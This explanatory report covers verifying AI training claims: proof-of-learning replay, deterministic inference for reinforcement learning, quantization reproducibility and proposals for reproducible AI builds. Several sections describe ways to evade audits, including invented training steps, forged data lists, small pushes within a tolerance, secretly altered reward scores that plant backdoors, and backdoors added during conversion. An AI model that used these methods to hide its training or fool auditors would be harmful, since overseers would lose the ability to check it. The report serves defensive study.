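Nguyen and colleagues trained 2,700 models for the scientists' side of the experiments, each with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. One design classified particle-physics events, another distinguished cats from dogs, and an autoencoder compressed and rebuilt images of handwritten digits. Some of the simulated scientists reversed gradient signs or corrupted part of the training data. Others stopped early and filled the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of their earlier statistics.

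| Share of runs | Physics events | Cats and dogs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Runs with reversed signs or corrupted data accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with 10% of steps invented accepted | 38% | 47% | 31% |
| Runs with 30% of steps invented accepted | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Runs with 50% of steps invented accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all of this success came from replaying segments. The neural network that looked for unusual steps rejected almost no runs at the chosen setting. The effective-signal test caught every run with 30% or more of its signs reversed, but on two of the three designs it caught none with 10% reversed. No statistical method the researchers tried could reliably tell invented runs from honest ones, because the invented statistics were copies of real ones. The scientist also reports the statistics, so a dishonest scientist could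 submit numbers from a separate honest run.

The statistics didn't save any computation either. Checking a run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once, mainly because the verifier trained a reference model. Replaying the ten segments took less than a second and a half. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't take less computation than retraining, but argue that retraining alone can't verify a run, because two honest runs from different starting weights end with different final weights. That is true if the blueprint doesn't specify the starting weights. If it includes the seed, as Open-1B's recipe does, a verifier with reproducible arithmetic can retrain the model and compare the final weights directly.

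On this evidence, a verifier who has the checkpoints should drop the statistical layer and replay more segments. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that replaying 29 segments would catch at least 95% of runs in which a tenth of the steps were invented. Replay also has gaps. The protocol doesn't require the segments to join up into one run that ends at the submitted model, so a scientist could record one run and submit the weights of another. Comparing hashes where one segment ends and the next begins would prevent this.

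### What can hide inside a tolerance

The cat-and-dog classifier's GPU calculations varied so much that the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a recorded end point could be wrong by 84% of the distance the weights had moved and still pass. In one run, the verifier happened to draw a segment in which the scientist had computed only 35 of the 50 steps, but the segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

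For a derivation claim, the greater worry is that the developer trained on one set of documents and declared another. For a training step that used a withdrawn document, the developer could search for other documents that would have changed the weights almost identically. If replaying the step with those documents gave a result within the tolerance, the auditor would confirm a false list of data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Thudi and others that, for any tolerance above zero, a forger with no limit on batch size would almost certainly succeed.

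Real forgers can't use unlimited batches, so Suliman and colleagues tested how close published forgery methods come to an exact match. They replayed training runs on tables of numbers, images and text to measure honest errors, and found that the forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who sets the tolerance no higher than the honest errors would catch those forgeries. The researchers suspect that finding an exact substitute among valid examples may be computationally infeasible even for simple models, but they haven't proved it, and someone may invent a better method.

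A developer could also add a small push towards some hidden behaviour in every segment. The auditor starts each replay from the developer's checkpoint, so the difference they measure doesn't include pushes from earlier segments. If each push is 1% of the distance the weights move in a segment, and all the pushes point the same way, 1,000 of them would shift the weights ten times as far as one segment does. Replaying a random sample of segments doesn't help, because every segment passes.

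Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an attack of this kind in *OVIG*. Their system checks outsourced fine-tuning by comparing gradients instead of weights. It sorts the differences between the provider's gradient and the replayed one by size and sets a limit at each of several points in that order, because a single total could hide large changes to a few numbers. The attacker knew all the limits and tried to push the model towards wrong answers on selected inputs without exceeding any of them. The attack never succeeded in tests on language, image and image-generation models. Each of three earlier methods, including proof-of-learning, let it through in at least one setting.

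Su and colleagues claim protection only against changes that show up in the gradients, and they exclude attacks on the optimizer's averages. They provide the best available evidence that an attacker can do little harm within a carefully measured tolerance, but that evidence covers only one family of adaptive attacks.

### Debian's rule and the case for tolerance

Debian's rebuilders accept only identical packages. This rule spares them from judging whether a difference between two programs is safe, which they couldn't tell from its size. Debian could be this strict because its volunteers removed most causes of variation without making the programs slower. A small change in a model's weights usually changes its output only a little, so measuring the distance between two models makes more sense than measuring the distance between two programs.

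People who favour a tolerance argue mainly that exact replay is impractical and adds overhead. Su and colleagues say that it is hard to use in optimized training systems, and that the special routines it needs can slow training or change how a developer would normally train. Differences between honest runs on different GPUs are small, and an auditor can measure them in advance. The researchers set their limits with honest replays on ten GPUs, and under fixed settings the check wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work. Checking added 14.3% to the computation. Fang and colleagues, though they broke a scheme based on tolerance, accept that developers need GPUs for large models and that GPUs add noise. Suliman and colleagues object to another group's proposal to allow no error. They agree that this may suit medical data and other high-stakes uses if the original hardware and software are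 available, but argue that without them an honest developer would often be unable to pass.

The argument that exact replay slows training too much is now weaker, at least for fine-tuning. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights using deterministic arithmetic, and all 2,100 steps they replayed matched bit for bit. None of 15,000 checks on honest records gave a false alarm. Each step took roughly 9% to 13% longer, and the models' accuracy was within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary 16-bit training. Each run lasted only 300 steps, so Open-1B's slowdown is still the best guide to how much exactness would slow a full pretraining run.

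If auditors use a tolerance, somebody has to choose it. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law could set acceptable ranges. Su and colleagues have the client, or someone acting for the client, measure the limits and publish them before the provider starts work, so the provider can't ask for wider limits after seeing the results. A developer that trains and releases its own model has no client, so an independent auditor would have to measure honest errors on the same kind of model and hardware and publish the tolerance before the developer begins the run.

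## Reinforcement learning: runs that generate their own training data

An auditor can replay a step of Open-1B because Gensyn published the whole corpus, and the seed determines which text each step used. Most developers train a base model further before they release it, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training code adjusts the model's weights based on its scores. During reinforcement learning, the model writes much of the text it trains on. This text doesn't exist before the run, so the developer can't publish a hash of it in advance. The harness that Donaghy and colleagues released covers only pretraining.

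One step of reinforcement learning usually goes as follows.

1. The training code gives the model a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt. Researchers call these answers rollouts or samples.
3. A grader scores every answer. In the simplest case, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
4. For each answer, the code works out which change to the weights would make that answer more likely. It multiplies the change by the answer's score minus the average score for the prompt, so good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely.
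5. The model writes the next batch of answers with its new weights.

In pretraining, a rounding difference changes the weights but not the text of later steps. In reinforcement learning it can change the text too.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software either picks the most probable one or draws one at random. Even always picking the most probable token can give different answers to the same prompt. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab traced this to the way servers group requests from many users. The server's kernels divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed atomic additions, but running a finished model normally involves none, so the same batch of requests gives the same bits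 every time.

To measure the effect, the lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model always picking the most probable token. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The lab fixed this with batch-invariant kernels, which add each token's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. To add 1,000 numbers for one token, an ordinary kernel might split them into four groups of 250 when the server is quiet and keep them together when it is busy. A batch-invariant kernel can always use groups of 256, with the remaining 232 in a smaller group. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

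The lab used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, only for its speed test, in which 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic ones. That is 61.5% more time, or about 38% fewer tokens per second. Hatta mistakenly attributes the 1,000 answers described earlier to Qwen3-8B and reports the slowdown as a 61.5% loss of throughput.

### Repeating a whole training run

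Reinforcement learning samples a model's answers at random, because a model that always gives its most probable answer has no alternatives to learn from. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, can make this sampling repeatable. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), it generates a random number for each candidate token from a seed, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. If two tokens have scores of −0.51 and −0.92 and the seed gives 0.10 and 0.90, the totals are −0.41 and −0.02, so the second token wins. The same seed and scores always give the same choice.

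The team combined this with the batch-invariant kernels and slime, a framework for reinforcement learning. For the weight updates, they used much the same settings as in vLLM's guide to repeatable runs. Two separate runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical training curves. This is good evidence that the runs were the same, although a hash of the final weights would have been stronger evidence.

Generating answers took 34.35% longer on average with the two faster attention routines, and between 24% and 46% longer in individual tests. LMSYS compares this with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines Lab measured, but the two teams generated answers of very different lengths, so the figures aren't directly comparable. In 2025 the method worked only for models that were spread over at most two GPUs and used all their weights for every token, which excludes the mixture-of-experts designs of many large models.

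Hatta also credits the SGLang work with making the arithmetic that generates answers match the arithmetic that trains on them, which LMSYS listed as future work. Thinking Machines Lab had done this in a small experiment. Without a match, the trainer may calculate slightly different probabilities for an answer from those used to generate it. In the lab's experiment, the model's scores collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this difference, but training went smoothly when both programs produced identical bits.

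### LLM-42: write quickly, then check

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) objected in *LLM-42* that batch-invariant kernels slow down everyone sharing a server. In their test, SGLang generated 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the speed fell to 415.

Rounding seldom changes the next token, and most kernels divide their sums the same way whenever the batch size is the same.

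1. It writes a few dozen tokens with ordinary fast kernels.
2. It recalculates those tokens together in a batch of fixed size, so the sums always divide the same way.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, replaces the one that differs, and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the intermediate results in memory with the recalculated ones and continues writing.

Recalculating tokens is typically 10 to 100 times more efficient than generating them, because the model can process existing tokens in parallel instead of one by one. When one of 11 requests was deterministic, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens a second.

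A verifiable reinforcement learning run would need every answer to be repeatable, so the checks couldn't be limited to a few requests. With every request checked, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight tests and 6% slower in the other. It rewrote at most 11% of the tokens. The researchers measured speed only on an 8-billion-weight model and did not try the system in a training run.

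All these methods are deterministic but not bitwise reproducible. Thinking Machines Lab notes that its example calculations may give different values on another GPU or with another version of PyTorch, so an auditor would need the developer's type of GPU and software. Gensyn could remove that restriction by extending RepOps's fixed arithmetic to text generation, but this would probably make generation slower.

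### Regenerating the samples or recording them

The most complete audit repeats the whole training run. The auditor starts from the same weights, gives the model the same prompts with the same seeds, runs the grader, and performs the updates. If the final hash matches, the samples must have come from the model, because the auditor's copy generated the same ones. This takes a lot of compute time because generating text is slow. It is also harder when the system generates answers while the trainer is still changing the weights. Timing can then determine which version of the model writes an answer, so the developer would have to record the version used for each one.

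The audit that takes less compute treats the samples as recorded inputs. The developer saves every prompt, answer and score, and the auditor replays only the weight updates. The archive need not be large. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved the samples from a run of 1,000 steps whose final batch had 4,096 answers. If every batch was that size and the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the archive would hold about 4 billion tokens, 1% as many as in Open-1B's training text. At four bytes per token, it would take up about as much space as one Open-1B checkpoint.

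Sheng and colleagues point out that replaying the updates exactly would reproduce the run. When they tried a replay with ordinary arithmetic, using the same starting model, samples, order and settings, the model's score on a mathematics test rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. With a correction for the growing difference between the original and replayed models, the replay's score followed the original's until about step 600, then dropped sharply.

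The cause is the average score that the update subtracts. Suppose a share *p* of the answers to a prompt were correct. Apart from a weight that depends on the algorithm, the average update pushes the replayed model to increase

*p* × [D(all answers, replayed model) − D(correct answers, replayed model)]

where D measures how far the replayed model's probabilities are from the distribution that produced the answers. The second term pulls the model towards correct answers, as intended. The first pushes it away from whichever model wrote the samples. While the two models are identical, that push is zero. Once rounding separates them, it drives them further apart.

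An auditor who accepts a tolerance therefore can't safely replay a long stretch of reinforcement learning from recorded samples. The auditor would have to use exact arithmetic or replay short segments from the developer's checkpoints. With short segments, the developer could still steer training through small changes that stay within the tolerance.

### Who wrote the samples, and who scored them

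Even an exact replay of the updates shows only that these samples and scores, applied to these starting weights, produce the released model. The replay would still match if the developer had edited the samples, written them by hand, generated a thousand and kept the hundred it preferred, or taken them from another model, such as the old one that had trained on the 40,000 withdrawn documents.

Sheng and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on the archived answers of one with 1.7 billion, without using the scores. On two mathematics tests, it did about as well as a model that learned directly from the finished larger model. They also used this method to retrain a model from its original starting point on its own archived answers. On four tests, the retrained model's scores stayed within about one percentage point of the original's on average throughout training. Matching a developer's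 published learning curve is therefore poor evidence that the developer used the declared method.

An auditor could use LLM-42's recalculation step to check the samples without regenerating them. The auditor would feed each recorded answer to the checkpoint that supposedly generated it, calculate the token scores at every position in parallel, add the random numbers from the seed, and confirm that each recorded token had the highest total at its position. This requires the arithmetic to give identical results when the model processes a finished answer and when it generates one, which Thinking Machines Lab's attention kernel makes possible. The developer must also fix the seeds in advance, for example by deriving them from the step and prompt numbers. Otherwise it could try many seeds and keep the answers it preferred.

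Verifiers need to check the scores separately. Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only the first is correct. The average score is 0.25, so the update weights the first answer by 0.75 and the others by −0.25. If the developer secretly gives the second answer a 1, the average becomes 0.5, and the update reinforces that wrong answer as much as the right one. A developer could plant a backdoor this way while publishing only samples the model really generated.

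The auditor can catch this by running the declared grader on the recorded answers, which is easy if the grader is an ordinary program. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that used only tasks a program could check. This avoided the need to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, whose errors could overwhelm the training signal. The choice would also help an auditor, because a reward model is itself trained and needs its own derivation claim.

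A tamper-evident log doesn't replace these checks. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning ledger that chains together hashes of every environment step and of the weights before and after each update. An auditor can replay the environment's responses and require them to match the record exactly. According to the paper, passing this test does not certify the original training process, its settings or the state of its random number generators.

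### Tools, web pages and human ratings

Developers also train models to run code, search the web and operate other software, and the results become part of the text that the model reads while it works. Fixing the model's random seed doesn't make these results repeatable. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), a report on programs that run AI agents, audited 17 launches of GAIA2, a test in which agents use simulated apps. It found that the simulator used Python's built-in hash function to order some results and seed some apps, but nobody had recorded the setting that makes the function repeatable. The operating system's random identifiers and the measured timing also varied.

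Software distributions avoid most such trouble by keeping builds off the network. Debian's policy forbids packages in its main collection from accessing the network while they build. Guix also isolates its builds, and allows a download only if the recipe specifies the file's hash in advance. A developer could apply the Guix rule to graders and simulated apps, but not to a model learning to search the live web. The model chooses which pages to read during the run, so nobody can list their hashes beforehand.

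| Input | Can an auditor generate it again? | What could support the developer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Score from an ordinary program | Yes | Running the program on the recorded answers |
| Score from a reward model | Yes, with its weights and matching arithmetic | The same, plus an audit of how the developer trained the reward model |
| Output of code or a simulated app | Usually, if the clock, identifiers and seeds are fixed | Running it again in the recorded environment |
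| Live web page | Often not, because pages change | A copy from an independent archive, or a signature from an outside party that relayed the page |
| Human rating | No | The rater's signature, and new ratings of a random sample |

A saved web page is a declared input that exists only after the run, like the rounding log that Srivastava and colleagues used. An auditor can use it to see what the model read, but not to confirm that the website ever displayed that page. A developer could fabricate a page containing a withdrawn article and record the page as a search result.

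Human ratings are even harder to check, since people disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier judgments. An auditor could ask new raters to score a sample and check whether they agree with the recorded ratings about as often as the original raters agreed with each other. This would expose ratings that were mostly or entirely made up, but probably not a few altered ones. When a developer uses ratings to train a reward model, an auditor can replay that training and has to trust only the ratings.

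### What developers have published

LMSYS has published the settings for repeatable runs, and some researchers release nearly everything else. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small study, has an archive of its code, settings, seeds, input checksums and score logs. The researchers kept no checkpoints, because anyone could regenerate them in about 5.5 hours on one GPU. But seeds and settings guarantee the same samples only if the generating software is deterministic. A rerun can confirm the study's findings, but without the original weights or their hash, it can't confirm that it produced the same model.

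It is hard to find a reinforcement learning run of a language model released with everything an outsider needs to replay it, including the samples, the scores, the grader and a hash for every step. Someone may have released one without much notice. The small study's full run cost $5.44 on a rented GPU, which suggests that a first attempt need not be expensive.

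## The proposal to require reproducible builds of AI systems

Gensyn made Open-1B replayable voluntarily. In June 2026 Masayuki Hatta argued that developers of some AI systems should not have that choice. He wants reproducible builds to do for AI what licences requiring developers to share their source code did for software.

The best known of these licences is the GNU General Public License (GPL), first released in 1989, which grew out of Richard Stallman's campaign for free software. Anyone may copy and change a GPL program, but anyone who distributes it has to offer the source code under the same terms, an arrangement known as copyleft. Hatta argues that copyleft protected users because a known process turns source code into a binary, so whoever holds the source can study the program and make a new version. Users of a trained model lack this protection because nobody can produce the weights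 from the training code alone.

Hatta also thinks AI tools are making copyleft easier to avoid. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who had long maintained the Python library chardet, used an AI coding agent to rewrite it in about five working days and replaced its copyleft licence with the permissive MIT licence. A comparison tool measured less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. Mark Pilgrim, the library's original author, objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well to claim an independent rewrite. The dispute had not reached a court when Hatta wrote. Hatta concludes that if anyone can easily have source code rewritten, rules should apply to the procedure that produced a system.

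His account of copyleft is oversimplified. The GPL requires distributors to supply source code and build scripts, but not a build that matches bit for bit, and as late as 2014 hardly any project offered one. Copyleft worked anyway, because a user who distrusted a binary could compile the source and run the result instead. Most people can't train a replacement for a large language model, so they need some way to check the weights they were given. This need is a better argument for the proposal than the historical one.

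### The seven requirements

Hatta writes about artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system that can improve or copy itself. He says the first five of his requirements also apply, with increasing effort, to existing and near-term systems.

1. Complete list of inputs. The developer publishes, in a form that software can read, the exact corpus, the preparation code, the hyperparameters, the initial weights or their seed, the optimizer's state at each checkpoint, and a description of the toolchain and hardware that others can check by hash. "Web pages collected in 2025" would not be enough, but a hash for every file, together with the files, would.
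2. Deterministic training. The declared inputs have to produce the declared weights bit for bit. A developer who can't manage this has to state a tolerance and the statistical test that goes with it. For example, the developer might declare that any replayed segment of 50 steps will end within 1% of the recorded weights.
3. Fixed toolchain and hardware. The developer either names the hardware that a replay needs or supplies libraries that make the hardware irrelevant. A run that only an H100 can repeat meets the requirement in the first way, and Open-1B's RepOps library in the second.
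4. Attestation by outsiders. Hatta suggests that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, or the industry group MLCommons, or a new consortium, could retrain models and publish the hashes. It might retrain a small model that hospitals use and post the result, as reproduce.debian.net does for packages.
5. A log of self-modification. A system that changes itself has to keep a signed log, to which it can only add, of every checkpoint, every change to its training code and every dataset it makes for its own use. If a model rewrote its own document filter overnight, the log would contain both filters and the documents the new one selected.
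6. Recursive verifiability. Every change that a system makes to its training code has to leave the training reproducible. Suppose it replaced its data loader with a faster one that read files in whatever order the disk returned them. This requirement would rule out the change.
7. Bearable cost. The rules should start with small, specialised models and allow auditors to check samples. The developer of a small medical model might have to permit a full retraining, for instance, while the developer of a much larger one would have to permit only the replay of random segments.

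Hatta calls the sixth requirement a research target and acknowledges that no existing design demonstrably meets it. He sees it as a counterpart to copyleft, which requires modified versions to carry the same licence, but here each version would pass on a technical property instead of a legal term. Auditors could run the changed code twice in different environments, as Debian's variance tests do. This would expose some violations but couldn't prove that there were none.

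As a fallback for the fourth requirement, Hatta would accept an outside body that only runs the finished model and publishes hashes of its answers. This is weak because it shows only that the answers are repeatable, and a model trained on undeclared documents gives repeatable answers too. The tolerance in the second requirement could also allow the small, accumulating changes that Su and colleagues tried to limit.

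Hatta concedes that full reproducibility of a trillion-weight model is, at 2026 prices, "not a meaningful obligation to impose on most actors". Replaying the whole Open-1B training run would take one H100 about 880 days. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens and using every weight for every token, would need about 15,500 times as much computation, so replaying its training with the same software would take about 37,000 H100s a year. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would reduce this figure, but a volunteer still could not afford the replay.

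To contain the cost, he recommends batch-invariant kernels and LLM-42's method of generating text quickly and checking it afterwards. Both were designed for text generation, so they would help more with reinforcement learning than with pretraining. In response to the objection that such rules would favour large companies, which can most easily afford to comply, he proposes scaling the obligations to the size of the model and giving the attestation work to a neutral consortium. However, the largest models would then face only sampled checks.

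### What existing standards require

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, all the code used to train and run the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

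The amount of data a developer must share depends on the law, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Developers must share data that anyone may copy and pass on. For data that is public or for sale, they must say where to get it. For data they can't share, such as medical records, they must describe what it is and how they collected it. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia and OLMo were among those that passed, while Llama 2 and Grok did not.

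*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which the Linux Foundation backs, sorts releases into three classes by how complete they are. For the top class, Open Science, developers must publish the training datasets under any licence or none, the code that prepared them, checkpoints and optimizer states from key stages of training, and log files. An auditor could replay parts of a run from such a release. But the framework only recommends that developers list their library versions, and it doesn't require them to name their hardware. Developers classify their own models, though others can dispute the classification.

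| | Open Source AI Definition | Model Openness Framework, top class | Hatta's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Shareable data, plus a description of the rest | All of it | The exact corpus |
| Toolchain | All training code and supporting libraries | The same, with library versions recommended | Pinned versions, hashes and hardware |
| Checkpoints | Optional | Key stages | Optimizer state at each checkpoint |
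| Matching rebuild | Not required | Not required | Required, or a stated tolerance |
| Who checks | Nobody certifies individual systems | The developer | Independent parties |

Training a substantially equivalent model cannot verify a claim about how the original was derived. In the example of the 40,000 withdrawn documents, a skilled person could follow the developer's description, train a similar model and get similar test scores, whether or not the developer had secretly used those documents. Hatta points out that even with everything from a top-class release, a rebuilder might not get identical weights.

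### Objections from free-software groups

The Open Source Initiative acknowledges that its definition of open source AI doesn't require full reproducibility, but argues that the information it does require makes reproducibility possible. Bradley Kühn (2024) criticized the definition in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, written on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects. His main complaint was that it "fails to require reproducibility by the public" of the process of building these systems. He attributed this to the Initiative's decision not to publish a definition that no existing system could meet, and thought it should have issued recommendations instead. He was less sure what the right rule would be, and expected a good answer to take at least a decade.

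The Free Software Foundation set a stricter standard. It said in its newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), that training data and the related scripts should give users the same freedoms as free software, which are to run, study, change and share it. Its slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference added that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. According to FOSS Force (2025), the foundation would call a diagnostic system trained on private medical records nonfree, but thinks that using it could be ethically excusable.

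In Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), Mo Zhou proposed that a model released without its original training data or training program was not free enough for Debian's main collection. Eight developers supported the proposal, but the project's page lists it as withdrawn, with no vote. According to Debian's copy of the appendix, Zhou admitted that almost no useful existing model could enter the main collection under this rule.

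The collection already contains an exception, gnubg, a backgammon program that includes neural network weights. Pappacoda (2025), in *Why you cannot apt install an LLM yet*, quotes a former maintainer of the program, who admitted that the weights had no source code in the proposed sense and that he hadn't given it much thought at the time.

Free training data would not be enough for Debian to rebuild AI models. In the Debian mailing list thread *Full open source datasets for testing and benchmarking?* (2025), a developer who packages software for running models pointed out that even fairly trivial models take dozens of GPU hours to train. Debian can recompile its packages at any time, but it has no comparable way to retrain models.

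### Why developers can't share every corpus

The Open Source Initiative's main defence is legal. Some laws let a developer train on a text but not redistribute it. Hatta gives the example of copyright exceptions for text and data mining, which let people copy works for computer analysis. Privacy rules restrict sharing health records and other personal data. Communities protect much Indigenous knowledge through arrangements that don't fit ordinary licences.

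The law also varies by country, so a work may be in the public domain where the developer collected it but under copyright where an auditor wants to download it. The Initiative therefore thinks that requiring developers to share all their training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open text. Gensyn worked within that limit, but nobody could train a model on private medical records that way.

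The Initiative suggests that users who object to unshareable data can remove it and train a new model on the rest. This gives them a more open model but no evidence about how the original was trained. Publishing a hash of every unshareable document would help only people who later gained lawful access to the text.

### What a signature shows

Developers have begun to sign their models. With tools such as Sigstore's, a developer signs a list of the released files' hashes, and anyone can then confirm that a downloaded file came from the holder of the key and has not been changed since. Unlike a rebuild, a signature does not show what the weights were made from. A developer that had secretly trained on the 40,000 withdrawn documents could still sign the resulting weights, just as Jia Tan signed the malicious xz archives.

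*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) identifies another gap. People who run open models on their own computers typically use a quantized copy of the weights the developer signed. This copy stores most weights in far fewer bits (often about 4 instead of 16) so that the model needs less memory. Usually someone other than the developer makes the copy. That person can sign it too, but the signature would be just as valid if they had planted a backdoor during the conversion.

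### Converting weights to a smaller format

Quantization is the step in making a model that most resembles compiling. A program called llama.cpp, which runs on an ordinary processor, reads the full weights and a few options and writes a new file.

The program divides the weights into small blocks. It stores one scale for each block and a small whole number for each weight. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.42, −0.18, 0.11 and 0.70 become 4, −2, 1 and 7, which stand for 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. In the more elaborate formats, the program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales have almost the same error, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the program keeps, and therefore change the file.

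In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face, two of which contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion under their protocol. The file format has no field for the compiler or its settings, so no file could have passed that part of the test. They also searched the publishers' descriptions and found that 19 named the release of llama.cpp but none named the compiler. The full weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the collections.

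They then tried to rebuild eight files that one publisher had made from four Qwen models. Using only the published descriptions, they matched one. After they supplied two missing settings, they matched seven on an ordinary PC processor and five on an Arm processor.

- The recipe. The usual label for a 4-bit file names a standard mix of precisions, but the publisher had stored some parts of the newer models differently. The published file revealed which parts, but no standard option reproduced the mix. For one model the publisher had released 23 versions, and Liu and Tsai matched none from the label alone and all 23 with the recipe.
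- The rounding. Compilers for Arm processors use the fused multiply-add by default, but the PC builds of recent releases didn't use it.

The file that never matched came from an older release of llama.cpp, whose build process compiled it for whatever processor the publisher's computer had. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and none reproduced the file. Two small files failed to match only on the Arm processor, because it stored blocks of zeros with different codes for the same numbers.

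In tests, the same program on the same machine always wrote the same file, so the conversion was deterministic. Switching off the fused operation made the output identical on a Mac and a Linux PC for all four formats in one test. The change had almost no effect on the tested model, whose perplexity was 10.750 with it and 10.744 without it, a difference that could be chance. A proposal to make this change in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

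The calibration file was harder to reproduce. Publishers often create one by running the full model on sample text to find out which weights matter most, and use it to guide the choice of scales. Liu and Tsai repeated this step with the same text and the stated release of llama.cpp, but none of the 186 sets of importance values matched the published ones. Using their file instead of the original changed 141 of the 335 parts of the converted model. The publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file as a declared input.

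Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a list of everything that went into the conversion. Rebuilders would repeat the work and post their results in a transparency log, so ordinary users would only have to look them up. Liu and Tsai insist on identical bits because they found that a statistical comparison can miss a carefully targeted edit. A match would link the small converted file to the full weights, but not to the training data, and it would not expose full weights designed to misbehave only after conversion.

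Liu and Tsai tested mainly one publisher's files and one conversion program, and they excluded methods that run on GPUs. Within those limits, the practices of software distributions apply almost unchanged, because the inputs are often public, the conversion needs no GPU, and the missing settings would fit in a few lines of text.

### When the inputs are secret

Hatta's first requirement relies on developers publishing their inputs. Developers of closed models don't publish their data or code, and usually don't publish their weights, but they could still let someone check a derivation claim in private.

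Suppose the developer published a hash of its corpus, code and settings before training, and a hash of each checkpoint during the run. An auditor could then work inside the company as follows.

1. The auditor chooses segments of the run at random, after the developer has published all the hashes.
2. The developer supplies the data and checkpoints for those segments, and the auditor confirms that they match the published hashes.
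3. The auditor replays the segments and compares the results with the next checkpoint.
4. The auditor signs a statement that gives the segments, the result and the hash of the final weights.

The hashes prevent the developer from preparing cleaner inputs for the auditor after training. If the developer had hashed a clean corpus in advance but trained on a different one, replaying the segments wouldn't reproduce the recorded checkpoints.

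The auditor could instead be a trusted third party that takes a copy of everything and replays the run. It would need its own GPUs. Storage is a small problem, since 10 trillion tokens at four bytes each would fill 40 terabytes. The developer would worry more about leaks, and the laws that prevent it from publishing some of the data might also prevent it from sharing that data with the auditor.

Another option is hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Liu and Tsai would use it only where nobody can repeat the work.

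| Arrangement | What outsiders have to trust |
|---|---|
| Public inputs, as with Open-1B | Tools that every auditor shares, such as RepOps |
| Auditor inside the company | The auditor, the company's computers, and the company's willingness to let the auditor report a failure |
| Third party with its own copy | The third party, and its independence from whoever pays it |
| Hardware that signs a statement | The manufacturer, and the developer's description of the secret inputs |

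Outsiders can't check a private audit. Anyone can rebuild Bitcoin Core, so a dishonest signer has to expect that someone will. If one auditor inside a company makes a mistake or gives in to pressure, nobody else is in a position to notice. The company may also choose and pay the auditor, and can replace one who reports a mismatch. It could reduce these problems by admitting several auditors from unconnected organisations and agreeing in advance to let each publish its result, whatever it is. Users would still depend on a small group they didn't choose.

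Closed models pose a further difficulty because customers never receive the file whose hash the audit produces. The company could have one model audited and use another to answer customers. A cryptographic proof like those Anthropic's FlashProve produces could link a reply to the audited weights, but this would take many times the normal amount of computation.

### Laws and purchasing rules

Hatta thinks regulation is moving towards his proposal. He notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties, and that people increasingly discuss reproducibility as a practical test of openness. But a developer can qualify for the exemption by releasing the weights under an open licence and publishing information about the model's design and use, which isn't enough for anyone to repeat the training. Similarly, if a developer promises to admit outside evaluators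 but doesn't give them the training data, the checkpoints and enough computing power, they can test how the model behaves but can't check what the developer made it from.

Hatta would apply at least the first four requirements to systems used in government, defence and safety-critical medicine, and add the fifth and sixth as the technology matures. Unlike the GPL, his proposal doesn't rely on copyright for enforcement. Governments could achieve much of this without a general law by refusing to buy a model unless independent auditors had replayed an agreed share of its training. A closed developer that wanted the contract would then have a reason to give the auditors access.
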